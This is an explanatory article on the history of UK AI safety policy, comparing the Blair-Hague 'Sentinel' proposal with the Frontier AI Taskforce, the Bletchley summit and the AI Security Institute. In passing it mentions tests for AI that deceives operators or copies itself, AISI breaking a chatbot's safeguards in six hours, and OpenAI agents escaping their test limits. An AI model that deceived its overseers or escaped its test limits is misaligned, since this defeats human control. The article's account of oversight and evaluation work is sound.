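# The Tony Blair Institute and the Sunak government's AI safety policy

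## What was the government already doing on AI safety before the report appeared?

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (the Blair institute) is a not-for-profit organisation that advises governments and publishes policy papers. Tony Blair, Labour prime minister from 1997 to 2007, founded it. On 13 June 2023 it published *A New National Purpose: AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain*. Blair issued the report jointly with William Hague, the Conservative leader he had beaten in the 2001 general election. Blair and Hague urged Britain to build a public AI safety laboratory called Sentinel and to strengthen the government's recently created taskforce. By early November, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, in office from October 2022 to July 2024, had given the taskforce a chair, hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park and founded the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), since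 renamed the AI Security Institute. The government had made several of these decisions before the report appeared, so not all of them resulted from it.

Foundation models are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, images or other data that can then do many different tasks. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2023 its leading developers were OpenAI, its American rival Anthropic, and Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Ministers wanted Britain to profit from these systems, and they also had to find out whether the next ones would be dangerous. Until May 2023 most of what they announced was meant to help Britain profit from AI.

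### February to April: building British capability

The June 2023 report was a sequel to *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), published on 22 February, which set out a programme for science and technology that ranged from pension funds and planning law to NHS data and digital identity. The two reports share a main title, and at least one news outlet confused them. Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair and William Hague call for a remade strategic state* presented the February report as a plan to rebuild the British state, with the Treasury as the chief obstacle.

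AI was one strand of the paper, and its main concern there was dependence on outside suppliers. The paper argued that Britain could not safely buy all its general-purpose AI from them if the technology was going to underpin public services, and that there might be only a few months left for policy to help domestic firms catch up. It recommended that the government procure such systems from a consortium of British companies and start an "elite public-sector research effort" modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind.

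The chapter on international partnerships dealt with safety. Blair and Hague warned of a race to the bottom in which AI would advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee it. They said Britain should therefore lead a multilateral scientific effort to develop the technology safely and under democratic control, citing CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and the International Space Station as precedents. They also asked for better measurement of AI progress, "even against speculative concerns", and for monitoring of the computing infrastructure that developers use to train AI. The institute had thus published proposals for a public AI laboratory and an international safety project nineteen days before the government announced its taskforce, so a comparison of its proposals with government policy needs to start before June.

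In the February report, Blair and Hague asked ministers to implement, quickly and in full, the recommendations of an independent review of the country's supercomputing needs that Sunak had launched as chancellor. The UK government's *Future of Compute Review* (2022) page first appeared on 13 June 2022. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), published on 6 March 2023, put the UK's share of global computing capacity at 1.3%, with no machine in the world's top 25. The review panel, led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Google research executive, recommended an exascale computer, one capable of a billion billion operations a second, by 2026. It also recommended an AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 top-grade AI chips by the summer of 2023.

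Ministers acted on both within the month. According to SCL's *Tech aspects of 2023 Budget* (2023), the March Budget set aside around £900 million for the exascale machine, subject to the usual business case, and also promised the research resource. This spending was for computing capacity and had little to do with safety. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, objected that the review panel had acknowledged the "novel risks" of compute-intensive AI in only one short paragraph and made no practical recommendations about them. The omission mattered to the think tank because it regards computing hardware, which is centralised, easy to count and hard to copy, as a good point of control.

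The government also announced the taskforce in March, in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and security strategy that RUSI's *UK Integrated Review Refresh* dates to 13 March. It was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and later the Frontier AI Taskforce; "the Taskforce" here covers both. Tech Monitor reported that week that the Taskforce would answer to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and that its job was to find ways in which foundation models could grow the economy, create jobs and benefit society. At the end of the month, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, used similar terms in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* (Donelan, 2023), describing a joint team of government and industry that would choose the right investments "to ensure the UK builds its capability".

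On 24 April, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, Sunak and Donelan gave the Taskforce £100 million of start-up funding and named the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce as its model. The Vaccine Taskforce, which Blair and Hague had praised at length in February, had bought vaccines very quickly, with outside experts in charge and a high tolerance for failure. The new Taskforce still reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

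The April announcement presented safety as a way to encourage the adoption of AI. The government wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety", and Donelan called the safety and reliability of these systems the greatest capability the country could develop. She argued that the public and business would then trust the technology enough to adopt it. The spending plans were also aimed at adoption. The Taskforce was to put its money into foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots in public services due within six months. The release gave no sign that the Taskforce would soon be asking whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon.

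### May and June: the turn to safety

Sunak's language on AI changed in May, around the G7 summit in Hiroshima. In April he had talked about growth, better-paid jobs and advances in healthcare, and had presented safety as part of a more innovative economy. Within days of the summit he was talking about "guardrails", and his government had publicly acknowledged a list of dangers that included threats to human existence.

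On 24 May 2023, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street, with Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, also present. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement by the prime minister and the executives, records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Reuters' *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023) reported the same range of risks and the voluntary safety measures the companies were considering.

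In the joint statement, the three executives also agreed to work closely with the Taskforce. The government now expected the Taskforce to "advance approaches to AI safety which will inform international approaches", a more outward-looking task than any of the pilots it had described a month earlier. Improving public services was still part of the Taskforce's purpose, and the passage on the Taskforce opens with it. But the shift in emphasis was public twenty days before the June 2023 report.

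Sunak then announced the summit on 7 June, while visiting Washington for talks with President Biden, in the UK government's press release *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. Countries, companies and researchers would meet in Britain that autumn to agree measures for evaluating and monitoring the most significant risks from AI, including those from frontier systems. To explain the decision, the government cited the G7 discussions, the Downing Street meeting, and a warning the week before from dozens of experts that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. Hassabis and Amodei both supplied statements welcoming the summit. The release also promoted Britain to AI businesses, citing the new London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, Palantir's choice of the UK for its European AI headquarters, and the freedom to move quickly that Britain had supposedly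 gained by leaving the EU.

On 12 June Sunak opened London Tech Week by praising the British approach to AI. He also announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. Blair and Hague published their report the next morning. Verdict presented it as a blow to Sunak, who was already trying to make Britain a leader in AI. Its article mentioned the report's proposal that the Taskforce should report directly to the prime minister, which the Taskforce already did in part.

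The Taskforce still had no chair. The government had said in April that it would appoint one in the summer, and on 18 June, five days after the report, it named the technology investor Ian Hogarth (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*).

| Part of the programme | Public by 13 June 2023 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| The Taskforce | Existence (13 March), £100 million and Vaccine Taskforce model (24 April), reporting line to the prime minister and technology secretary | Name of the chair |
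| International summit | UK as host, autumn date, focus on safety (7 June) | Venue and guest list |
| Public computing | About £900 million for an exascale machine, plus the AI Research Resource (March) | Business case and delivery |
| Work with the AI companies | Agreement to work with the Taskforce (24 May), promise of model access (12 June) | Terms of access |
| A permanent public body for AI safety | Nothing | AISI |

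### Where the programme came from

The people involved have given more than one account of its origins, and the accounts explain different parts of it.

In December 2022, two months before the first Blair-Hague report, the AI Council told ministers to build national capability in large language models, the kind of foundation model behind ChatGPT. The Council was an independent committee of experts that advised the government. In February 2023, a BT executive who sat on it told MPs that Britain was in an "AI arms race" and should invest in a national model. Tech Monitor also quoted Mike Wooldridge of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, as saying that the institute had been pressing for a sovereign capability for a year.

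In April, the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), a briefing meant to help shape the new Taskforce, listed seven functions that Britain needed. The first was a "proving ground" for rigorously testing what foundation models can and cannot do before they are deployed. This is close to the work AISI later took on, and it came from the advisers whom Blair and Hague proposed to replace in June.

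The person who appears most often is Matt Clifford, who co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk science. TIME magazine's profile credits him with helping to design the Taskforce. This is consistent with the UK government's statement in April that he would advise Sunak and Donelan on its development until a permanent chair arrived. Tech Monitor had named him as the chair in March, so either the plan changed or the early reporting was imprecise. Blair and Hague quoted him twice in February, on AI and on entrepreneurship, which shows only that they knew his writing.

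Clifford later became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, and soon after it took place he explained to MPs the decision to hold it. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), taken on 8 November, he said Sunak had been impressed by the speed of investment. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had reportedly cost about $60 million, and Clifford expected developers to spend ten to a hundred times as much on the models of 2024. More money reliably produced more capable models, but even the developers could not predict what a new model would be able to do in a given field, and by default a very wide range of people would get access to it. Existing systems had already surprised their creators. According to Clifford, Sunak concluded that governments had a short period of calm in which to act.

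Sunak gave his own account three years later. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to the Downing Street meeting with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Sunak said the three warned him that their systems were improving faster and faster, and that this would affect the state, the labour market and the country's security. He said the speed was "surprising even to them".

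The detail about surprised developers matches what Clifford had told MPs in 2023, which makes it less likely that Sunak was reshaping the story in hindsight. But both men were explaining a policy they had made, so neither is an independent witness. The meeting on 24 May also cannot explain the Taskforce, which by then had existed for ten weeks and had its £100 million, or the G7 leaders' earlier discussion of AI in Hiroshima. Sunak announced the summit fourteen days after the meeting.

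## What did the June 2023 report ask the government to do?

The report's main safety proposal was a permanent public body called Sentinel. By 13 June the government had already announced some version of almost everything else in its later AI safety programme. The report also gave advice on the Taskforce, computing and diplomacy, and made dozens of recommendations that had little to do with safety, such as using AI to run the national grid more efficiently. A team of four wrote the text, and Blair and Hague signed the foreword.

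### The case for a public laboratory

American companies did most of the frontier research in 2023, and Blair and Hague accepted that many of the leading developers had behaved "very responsibly". They gave three reasons not to rely on this continuing. Competition pushes companies to put safety second. A company in control of very advanced AI could become more powerful than any private organisation in history, and perhaps than the state. And a government cannot regulate something it does not understand and cannot predict. They argued that Britain was in that position because its officials lacked the expertise to question what the AI companies were doing.

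These reasons support different remedies. Competition is a reason for rules that bind every company equally, and a government can write those without owning a laboratory. Corporate power calls for a counterweight, but a laboratory is a weak one, since knowing what a company's model can do does not give the state the power to stop it. Only the government's lack of knowledge is a direct reason for a public laboratory. The companies had that knowledge, so a government without its own laboratory would depend on the people it was trying to regulate.

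Blair and Hague's evidence was also strongest on this point. They said the government's advisers had not noticed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, or its use in those models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. The AI Council's advice on language models came just after ChatGPT's release, which fits this account. Blair and Hague gave no example of a company neglecting safety to keep up with a rival to support their claim about competition.

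Nathan Benaich, an AI investor who spoke at a launch event, wrote in Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain* that nobody had shown how current systems could lead to an AI bent on destroying the world. Blair and Hague listed loss of control among the risks, but their case for a laboratory does not depend on it. A government also needs expertise to judge whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, a risk they described as an immediate concern.

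### Sentinel

Sentinel would have been a national laboratory with its own site, working alongside the companies and growing into an international network. Blair and Hague gave it three objectives:

- To develop ways of examining, controlling and containing advanced AI systems, and to devise regulation at the same time. Much of this work would consist of evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Sentinel would decide which tests were the right ones, invent new ones and keep some secret, so that nobody could train a future model to pass them.
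- To keep Britain and its partners close to the cutting edge, and to advise them. Sentinel might, for example, judge whether superintelligent AI was likely within two years and help to coordinate a slowdown.
- To support a wider range of research. Blair and Hague thought companies were concentrating too heavily on large language models, and wanted the state to look for algorithms that people could interpret and control more easily.

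Sentinel was supposed to assess the frontier of AI without advancing it, unless safety improved too. The search for new algorithms would have made that rule hard to follow. Blair and Hague hoped to find algorithms that could match the abilities of language models if scaled up, and finding them would have opened another route to very powerful AI.

They also set four "red lines", conditions without which they expected the project to fail. Sentinel needed enough money to work at the cutting edge. It needed the same freedom that Parliament had given the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, including freedom to recruit top technical staff. Its leader had to be a technical expert, such as the head of a leading company's laboratory. And its information security had to be good enough to keep dangerous models away from hostile actors and to contain dangerous systems.

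None of this would work without access to the companies' models. Blair and Hague suggested that companies could start by pledging to hand over their code and other details, which could become a legal duty if enough countries agreed. They also proposed offering companies public data in return and making membership compulsory for the largest ones under international law. Finally, they proposed requiring Sentinel's evaluations before a company could supply its most capable models to participating governments. This last idea looks the most practical, because governments can set conditions on what they buy without waiting for a treaty.

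Blair and Hague said Sentinel would "loosely resemble" a CERN for AI. They also wanted it to become the "brain" of an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear watchdog. Sentinel would start by promoting best practice in the top companies and aim to take on the international regulation of AI as a whole within five years.

CERN is a poor model for that second role. Elliot Jones, a researcher whom Blair and Hague thanked in their acknowledgements, examined the general idea of a CERN for AI in an essay for Chatham House's *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (2024). He pointed out that CERN has concentrated on fundamental science rather than technical standards or benchmarks. Sentinel's main task, by contrast, was testing. Jones thought the IAEA or similar bodies might be better models for international governance,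 and that a CERN for AI could be too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary.

Sentinel would also have differed from CERN in how it was controlled. CERN's member states have one vote each, which stops any of them from abusing its position. Sentinel would have started as a British laboratory, because Blair and Hague wanted to launch it at once and invite allies to join later. They promised that Britain would not use membership as leverage in other negotiations or charge partners a premium, but they did not explain how partners would share control.

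### Could one body research, advise and regulate?

Blair and Hague wrote, "Regulation is research; research is regulation." People were still discovering new abilities in models already released, and no theory could predict what the next models would do. A regulator working from fixed rules would therefore always be behind, and would need a research programme to know what to look for. This is a good argument for researchers and regulators working closely together, but it does not show that they should belong to the same organisation.

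It is unclear how much regulating Sentinel itself would do. Blair and Hague wrote that it would act "in part as an advisory system", and that in the medium term Britain should set up an AI regulator "in tandem with Sentinel", which implies two bodies. But on launch day a member of their team called Sentinel a "research laboratory and regulator" in a forum post, *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*. The Guardian's *AI could be most substantial policy challenge ever, say Blair and Hague* (2023) also reported that the laboratory would aim to become an international regulator.

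A single body would have faced several conflicts. It would have relied on companies for models, staff and possibly its director, and then had to rule against them. Companies might have told it less once it could block their products. Its scientists would have judged language models while promoting alternatives to them. Two of the underlying problems appear in Chatham House's essay, which says that a public institution depends on companies for information if it does not build the most capable systems, and that large technology firms could capture it.

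Separating the regulator from the laboratory removes most of these conflicts, and the Blair institute later argued that AISI should not regulate. But it also means giving up the five-year aim as written, since Sentinel would supply evidence for someone else's decisions.

### Was £1 billion a year realistic?

Blair and Hague set no budget for Sentinel. They cited DeepMind's spending of about £1 billion a year as a reference point, and assumed that most of it went on salaries and computing. They added that funding nothing would be better than funding a laboratory too small to matter globally.

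Blair and Hague estimated that the government was investing a total of £200 million to £300 million a year in AI, so a Sentinel on DeepMind's scale would have cost three to five times as much. They wanted ministers to divert money from other large commitments, and said Britain needed extra resources on the scale of HS2, its high-speed railway project. Verdict applied the HS2 comparison to the national laboratory, but Blair and Hague were describing investment in AI and science more broadly. Verdict also quoted Hague wondering whether the country would regret spending £100 billion on a railway and £1 billion on a supercomputer.

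Later spending suggests that no British government was likely to pay for a safety laboratory of this size. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, but this was for British companies and hardware. In October 2026, after AI models had caused security incidents during testing, the government pledged AISI an extra £120 million as part of a new funding package, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The aims of public research funding had also become more modest. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, described it as a recognition that Britain could not compete with big technology companies on cash and computing alone.

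Sentinel may not have needed the £1 billion. DeepMind was building frontier systems, and testing a model takes far less computing than training one. Sentinel would have needed sums like DeepMind's only if it had tried to scale up new algorithms from its research. Blair and Hague's own examples also weaken their all-or-nothing rule. They praised Mila, a publicly funded institute in Montreal, and EleutherAI, an open-source research group, for achieving a lot with little money.

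The minister told the Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to the Mythos and Fable models before their release. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) credits AISI with giving Britain international standing "that capital cannot buy". This access and standing are valuable, but they fall well short of the regulatory role Blair and Hague had in mind.

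### The dispute with the Alan Turing Institute

Part of Sentinel's funding was to come from the Alan Turing Institute (the Turing). Blair and Hague wanted to wind down the Turing's AI work and have it focus on areas such as digital twins, which are computer replicas of physical objects or systems. They wrote that the Turing had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge", and that its latest AI strategy contained little or nothing about large language models.

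Sir Adrian Smith, director of the Alan Turing Institute, called the criticism "ill-informed" in a statement to Times Higher Education and said the Blair institute had not sought a wide range of opinions. He argued that the Turing applied AI to national problems with partners in industry and the public sector, and could offer the government advice from experts across the country. He asked for significant investment in AI research.

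The complaint about consultation is partly fair. The acknowledgements name a reasonable spread of eighteen people from companies, universities and research organisations. Three worked at DeepMind, one of the companies Sentinel would have examined, and none of the eighteen is listed under the Turing. Blair and Hague had accused the Turing of missing the advances at the frontier, but Smith defended its applied work. Mike Wooldridge's claim that the Turing had been pressing for a sovereign capability for a year would have been a more direct reply.

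Benaich, who was among the people Blair and Hague thanked, agreed with them, writing in Air Street Press that the Turing had failed to deliver. The Turing stayed open through years of criticism and further calls to close it, and a review then found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

### The Taskforce

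Blair and Hague supported the Taskforce but saw a problem with modelling it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had one clear job, to buy vaccines as soon as possible. The new body still had to work out where it could be useful, so they proposed two phases. It would first explore, free to invest as it went, and then take a shortlist of priorities to the prime minister and pursue those as single-mindedly as the Vaccine Taskforce had pursued its own goal. Its objectives would be to make AI safe and democratic and to get it into use for the public good.

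Its lead would report directly to the prime minister. It would hire its own team, and legislation would give it the same legal freedoms as the Vaccine Taskforce. Blair and Hague considered £100 million too little because it was less than a tenth of Google DeepMind's annual budget. They asked for an urgent review but did not name a figure.

The report also asked the government to exempt the Taskforce from the Treasury's usual assessment of business cases, which requires applicants to predict what a project will deliver. Researchers often cannot do this. That is a sound argument for exempting exploratory research, but a weaker one for exempting purchases of chips or buildings, which the Taskforce might also have made.

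To bring expertise into government, the report proposed "tours of duty", in which technical specialists and executives would spend a year in government while senior officials spent time in technology companies. It called for a code of conduct to limit regulatory capture, the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, but stressed that the code must not be onerous. It also recommended dissolving the AI Council and giving leading technology companies more say. This conflicts somewhat with the report's warning about corporate power, but there was little alternative if, as the report argued, most of the people who understood frontier AI worked for those companies.

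### Computing power

Blair and Hague asked the government to expand its planned AI Research Resource from an initial 3,000 accelerators to 30,000. Accelerators are chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that perform many calculations at once, as AI training requires. Blair and Hague said OpenAI had used ten times the original figure to train one model, so even their larger request would have given all British researchers together only as many as OpenAI had used for that model.

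The planned exascale computer would serve many fields of science besides AI. Blair and Hague wanted the government to have that capacity within a year instead of by 2026, renting it if necessary. They calculated that on the original timetable the British state could train roughly one model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI had done so.

Benaich also thought the official targets were too low. He cited Anthropic's proposal that the United States spend $4 billion over three years on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. At that rate, 30,000 GPUs would cost about $1.2 billion, roughly equal to what the government had already set aside for the exascale machine. Blair and Hague did not say how much their request would cost.

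Blair and Hague proposed safeguards to accompany the expansion of public computing power. Several came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, whose criticism of the original computing review they endorsed. Users who wanted more public computing power would face closer scrutiny. Companies selling very large amounts of computing power would have to check who their customers were, as banks do. Developers would report any training run that used at least as much computing power as GPT-4's, which could alert a government to a powerful model before its release. Blair and Hague wrote that developers should be "required or encouraged" to report these runs, which left open whether reporting would be a legal duty.

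### Diplomacy and regulation

Abroad, Blair and Hague wanted Britain to seek agreement from as many countries as possible, including China, on broad principles with no legal force, and from smaller groups on detailed rules. They reasoned that no government wants AI it cannot control, even if the Chinese Communist Party wants control for reasons of its own. They also proposed an agreement among the nuclear powers to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

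The report recommended a new UN framework for binding rules, limited to the most urgent dangers, such as autonomous weapons and the use of AI in laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens. Governments would also discuss outright bans on some kinds of AI, including AI that can copy itself without human help, AI that deceives strategically, and highly capable agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own instead of assisting a person.

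The report called for British rules that were lighter than the EU's and close to American standards at first, with a technically expert regulator to follow. The wording on Europe seems to have been sensitive. The web version of the foreword, which The Independent's *UK should set up ‘national lab’ to become world leader in AI* followed, describes Britain working with the EU on a model aligned with US standards. In the PDF of Blair and Hague's report on Hague's website, the same passage mentions only "its allies".

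### First reactions

Two days after publication, Tim Smith (2023) questioned Blair in *Tony Blair thinks AI will save Britain*. Blair had no answer on how to enforce labels on deepfakes when people can edit the labels out, or on how to stop an AI tutor from giving children false information. He wanted policymakers to work these things out with the people building the technology. The Guardian reported that Labour, then in opposition, was already considering a separate AI regulator, and that its digital spokeswoman, Lucy Powell, had called for a licensing system.

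The government responded on 28 June at an event that Chatham House held in partnership with Microsoft and the Blair institute. In Chatham House's transcript, *Global AI Governance*, Blair singles out one recommendation on how government should organise itself, that the Taskforce should report to the prime minister. He also agrees that a new agency should regulate AI, provided that very good people run it. Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, sent a recorded message calling the report "compelling" on the promise of AI and on Britain's need to stay at the forefront. Her praise was a courtesy to one of the event's organisers, and she did not commit the government to any of the report's recommendations.

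## How closely did the Taskforce, the Bletchley summit and AISI match the proposals?

By the end of 2023 Britain had a public body, AISI, to test the most capable AI models, which was the central job Blair and Hague had planned for Sentinel. AISI has never been able to make a company hand over a model or stop a company from releasing one. The government did much of what Blair and Hague had asked on China, but it kept the Alan Turing Institute as the national institute for AI, although they had wanted to end its AI work.

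### The Taskforce under Ian Hogarth

The UK government named Ian Hogarth chair of the Taskforce on 18 June 2023. He had founded a start-up, Songkick, and a venture capital fund, Plural, and had co-written an annual survey of AI progress since 2018. The government announced that he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, with the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. This was nearly the direct line to the prime minister that Blair and Hague wanted, but the government had already decided on it in the spring. Delegated authority is weaker than the legal freedoms Blair and Hague had requested, because ministers can withdraw it without asking Parliament.

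Appointing an investor created a conflict of interest. Hogarth had to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. One was Anthropic, which, according to The New York Times, was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth later called his choice "expensive". His terms were much stricter than the light code of conduct that Blair and Hague had proposed for industry secondees.

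Hogarth's main task in his first months was safety research ahead of the summit, rather than the public service pilots ministers had planned in April. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* says that by 2 November, four months of work had produced the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models.

The government then split the Taskforce's work. AISI took over safety research and testing, while DSIT, the science and technology department, kept the work on public services and on Britain's own AI capabilities. Blair and Hague had wanted one body to do all of this after an exploratory phase. Hogarth had little time for that phase because, when he arrived, the Taskforce already had a subject and a deadline from the summit.

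### The summit at Bletchley Park

About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023). Reuters' *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) reported that China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, was ready to help build an international "governance framework".

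*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. The attending governments agreed to identify the risks they shared, build scientific understanding of them and develop their own policies in response. They accepted that those policies might differ and created no means of enforcement.

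The Bletchley Declaration is very close to the loose agreement on principles that Blair and Hague had proposed. They had also hoped for an early agreement on nuclear weapons, which the Declaration does not mention.

On the second day of the summit, a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. China is not on the list. Blair and Hague had also proposed moving from a broad group to narrower ones, but they wanted those to write enforceable rules. The summit group instead "recognised the importance" of working together to test models before and after release.

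The government said the result moved away from leaving safety solely to the companies. That fairly describes the principle, but in practice the companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models and faced no penalty if they withdrew.

The statement also gave each government a role in testing models developed "within their countries". Most frontier developers were American, so this wording gave Britain little basis for testing the models it most wanted to see. Another clause preserved other governments' right to protect their citizens but did not guarantee them access to models before release.

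The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions from some participants that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis, that developers might have to prove some models safe before releasing them, and that governments should test models during training. The second suggestion is stricter than anything Blair and Hague had proposed for Sentinel. The participants left all three suggestions for later summits in South Korea and France.

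### AISI and Sentinel

AISI's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The evaluations would cover four areas:

- capabilities that could help someone do harm, such as making weapons or mounting cyberattacks;
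- effects on society, including manipulation and bias;
- the strength of a system's safeguards;
- abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or self-copying.

AISI matched much of the description of Sentinel. Both were to concentrate on the most capable models, invent new tests as well as run existing ones, and recruit technical specialists into government. Sentinel was supposed to look for safer kinds of AI that companies were neglecting, and AISI's research programme included "novel approaches to safer AI systems" that others had not explored enough. Blair and Hague wanted some tests kept secret, and AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

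The two designs differ in what happens after a bad test result. Sentinel was supposed to grow into a regulator. DSIT wrote that AISI "is not a regulator", would not decide government regulation and would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model. It also would not certify a system as safe, because its tests might miss something. That last limit is sensible for any laboratory, including Sentinel, since a test can show that a model will help someone make a weapon, but a clean result may only mean that the testers did not find the right question.

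AISI also sees less of each model than Sentinel would have with access to the companies' code. In 2026 The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers received no information about how the leading models were trained. They can still learn a great deal by attacking finished models. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined, and they broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But outsiders who can only question a model have much less evidence about why it behaves as it does than a developer that knows what went into it.

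Blair and Hague had set conditions for Sentinel's success, and AISI meets them to varying degrees. They wanted a technical expert in charge. Hogarth had been an investor, and Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in May 2026, had been a senior AI official at the intelligence agency GCHQ. But AISI has hired researchers from OpenAI and Google, even though staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year. Some recruits turned down packages worth millions to join.

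DSIT promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as AISI could show that it still needed it. Blair and Hague had wanted a budget with strong protection from the Treasury, and this commitment was long but conditional. By May 2026 AISI had about 100 staff and £360 million of government backing, and ministers pledged a further £120 million that October. Even if the £360 million were a single year's spending, it would be little more than a third of the £1 billion a year that Blair and Hague cited for DeepMind. It is still large for a government body of this kind, as the American equivalent was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

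Sentinel was also supposed to grow by admitting other countries as members. Blair and Hague thought Britain could lead partly because the US government "would likely be hesitant to carry out public-sector research". That forecast proved wrong in less than five months, when AISI opened with a new US AI Safety Institute and the government of Singapore as its first partners. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Several of them use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. The result is a set of national institutes that share methods. The idea may have spread partly because no country has had to accept British control of a common laboratory.

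### Access by consent

AISI's work depends on companies agreeing to show it their models. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found in May 2024 that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. In a statement on WiredGov, the committee called on the next government to name any company that withheld its models.

Labour won the election that July and at first planned to legislate. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes a promise of binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models and a statutory footing for AISI. The statutory footing was meant to strengthen voluntary cooperation, so it might not have included a power to demand models. In March 2025 Hansard still recorded an "ambition" to legislate. Four months later an MP asked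 whether AISI would get statutory powers. The minister, Clark, replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

Voluntary access has nonetheless allowed AISI to test models. It had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to Hansard. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

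The arrangement then failed in a way Blair and Hague had not foreseen. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the reason as "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access resumed after 17 days. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, following work with the developers and the US government.

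Blair and Hague had worried about companies refusing to cooperate, and their remedies put obligations on companies. A British law requiring access would help AISI with a reluctant company, but would be less useful with one whose own government had told it to wait. Blair and Hague's proposal to make testing a condition of selling models to participating governments might have worked better, since it would give the company a commercial reason to press the US government to allow AISI's testing.

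MPs have kept pressing for legal powers. In September, after OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models or halt their deployment.

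Narayan has been cautious about legislating. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him as unwilling to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Four days after the article appeared, he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The changes the Cabinet Office described were still exploratory. They concerned protecting essential services and reporting incidents, and would not give AISI a right to see models.

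### A new name and a new home

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also told Parliament that the name matched the priorities the team had "always focused on", and that its work did not centre on free speech or deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

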